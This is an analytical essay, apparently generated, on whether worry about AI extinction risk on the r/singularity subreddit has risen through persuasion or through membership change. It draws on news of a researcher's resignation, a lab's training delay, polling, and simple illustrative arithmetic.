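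Yang, Han and Diesner studied 26 AI-related forums from 2005 to early 2023 in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (2025). They classed the replacement of workers as an emerging topic, and AI and civilization as one that had faded and come back. So worry about jobs was already growing before most of r/singularity's members had joined. Discussion of humanity's future seems to come and go, so a burst of it in any one year may not be part of a trend.

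The Lurk Report, a newsletter, counted 26 posts about robots in its month of r/singularity threads from spring 2026, with more than 48,000 upvotes and 8,700 comments in total. In a thread about drones and ground robots capturing enemy positions, one commenter wrote that we are "far from terminators" but have entered a new era of warfare. In another, about universal basic income, a commenter argued that payments would not be enough if 20 people owned everything. The newsletter described the forum's old quarrel between accelerationists and sceptics as messier than before, with users now arguing over what counts as evidence. One writer selected these examples, but they fit the Reddit-wide pattern of concern about who controls AI and what it is already doing.

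### Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's delay

The risk of human extinction from AI became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives." His post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people took Hubinger's statement as a blunder or as fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing, though Axios pointed out that prominent figures had been giving similar numbers for years.

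Two months later, Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

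A search turned up no r/singularity thread on either event, so nobody can yet compare the forum's reaction with its reaction to the 2023 letter. Even if threads surface, the comparison will need care, because the letter called for every lab to stop for six months, while Anthropic chose on its own to delay one model by six weeks. Someone who mocked the letter as unworkable could applaud the delay without having changed their mind, since a company can slow down by itself without China's agreement. Someone who supported the letter could call the delay a gesture. A better comparison would look at the reasons users give and count how many now say that extinction is a real possibility, whatever they think of the remedy.

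The pessimists' side of that count might also rise for reasons unrelated to argument. Fortune (2026) tried to explain why Coxon's warning spread so widely by citing the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they hear it often, and then repeat it to others. The former accelerationist on r/singularity made a very similar complaint about accelerationists in 2023, saying that constant repetition had set the forum's mood. Repetition could make extinction seem either absurd or likely, so the changes in opinion it causes don't show who is right.

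### The forum and the American public

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% too slowly. Nobody has asked r/singularity's members the same question. Their excited posts about each new model and the forum's positive lean in 2023 suggest that their views differ from the public's, but someone who upvotes a robot video may still think AI is developing too fast.

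The poll is also about the pace of AI. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before concern about extinction became mainstream, and Fortune reported that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict new data centres over the summer. Many of the 64% may therefore have been thinking about their electricity bills. Even if r/singularity's members turned out to be far less worried than the public about the pace of AI, they might be more worried about extinction, because they think superintelligence is possible and many other people don't.

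Pollsters also try to reach a representative sample of American adults, while r/singularity's users live in many countries and choose whether to join and when to post. The poll is useful mainly for describing the population that many of the forum's newcomers come from.

### Changed minds or changed members

If r/singularity has become more worried, its members may have been persuaded, but an influx of worried newcomers could produce the same shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forum has 1,000 users, 200 of whom (20%) are worried about extinction. Another 1,000 people join, 500 of whom (50%) are worried. The forum now has 700 worried users out of 2,000, so the share has risen from 20% to 35%.

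r/singularity has grown far more than that. It went from about 955,000 members in mid-2023 to roughly 4.0 million in November 2026, which means more than three newcomers for every earlier member. With the same invented percentages, the worried share would reach about 43%. The 50% is a guess, and people who seek out a forum about the singularity may well be keener on AI than most. But with 64% of Americans saying that AI is moving too fast, it isn't an outlandish guess.

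Departures can have the same effect. If 300 of the 800 unworried users in the original forum leave for a forum like r/accelerate, the 200 worried users become 29% of the 700 who remain. On r/singularity, departures have little effect on the membership as a whole, because the larger breakaway forum in Notifier's directory has less than 1% as many members and people can belong to both. They could have a much larger effect on what visitors read. Only a few thousand people wrote the r/singularity comments in the Rochester study, and the users who care enough to move to a forum for AI maximalists are probably among those who used to comment most.

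Persuasion could produce the same totals. If nobody joins or leaves the forum of 1,000, and 150 of the unworried users become worried, the share also goes from 20% to 35%. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could find accounts that commented on extinction in both 2023 and 2026 and compare their comments from the two years. If most of them hold the same view as before, the newcomers are responsible for the shift. The method would miss everyone who reads without writing, as well as people who changed their minds and deleted their old comments out of embarrassment.

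Membership rose from about 2.26 million on the archived front page of spring 2024 to about 3.81 million in Notifier's directory in early 2026, an average of more than 400,000 every half-year. Newcomers could therefore account for at least some of the change that the LessWrong commenter noticed. They could account for much less in 2026, because the subreddit gained roughly 240,000 members over the past year, about 6% of the total, according to The Hive Index. If 35% of members were worried at the start of that year and every newcomer was worried, the share would have reached only about 39%. Any large rise in worry after Coxon's resignation would have to come mostly from existing members who changed their minds or from worried members who had previously kept quiet.
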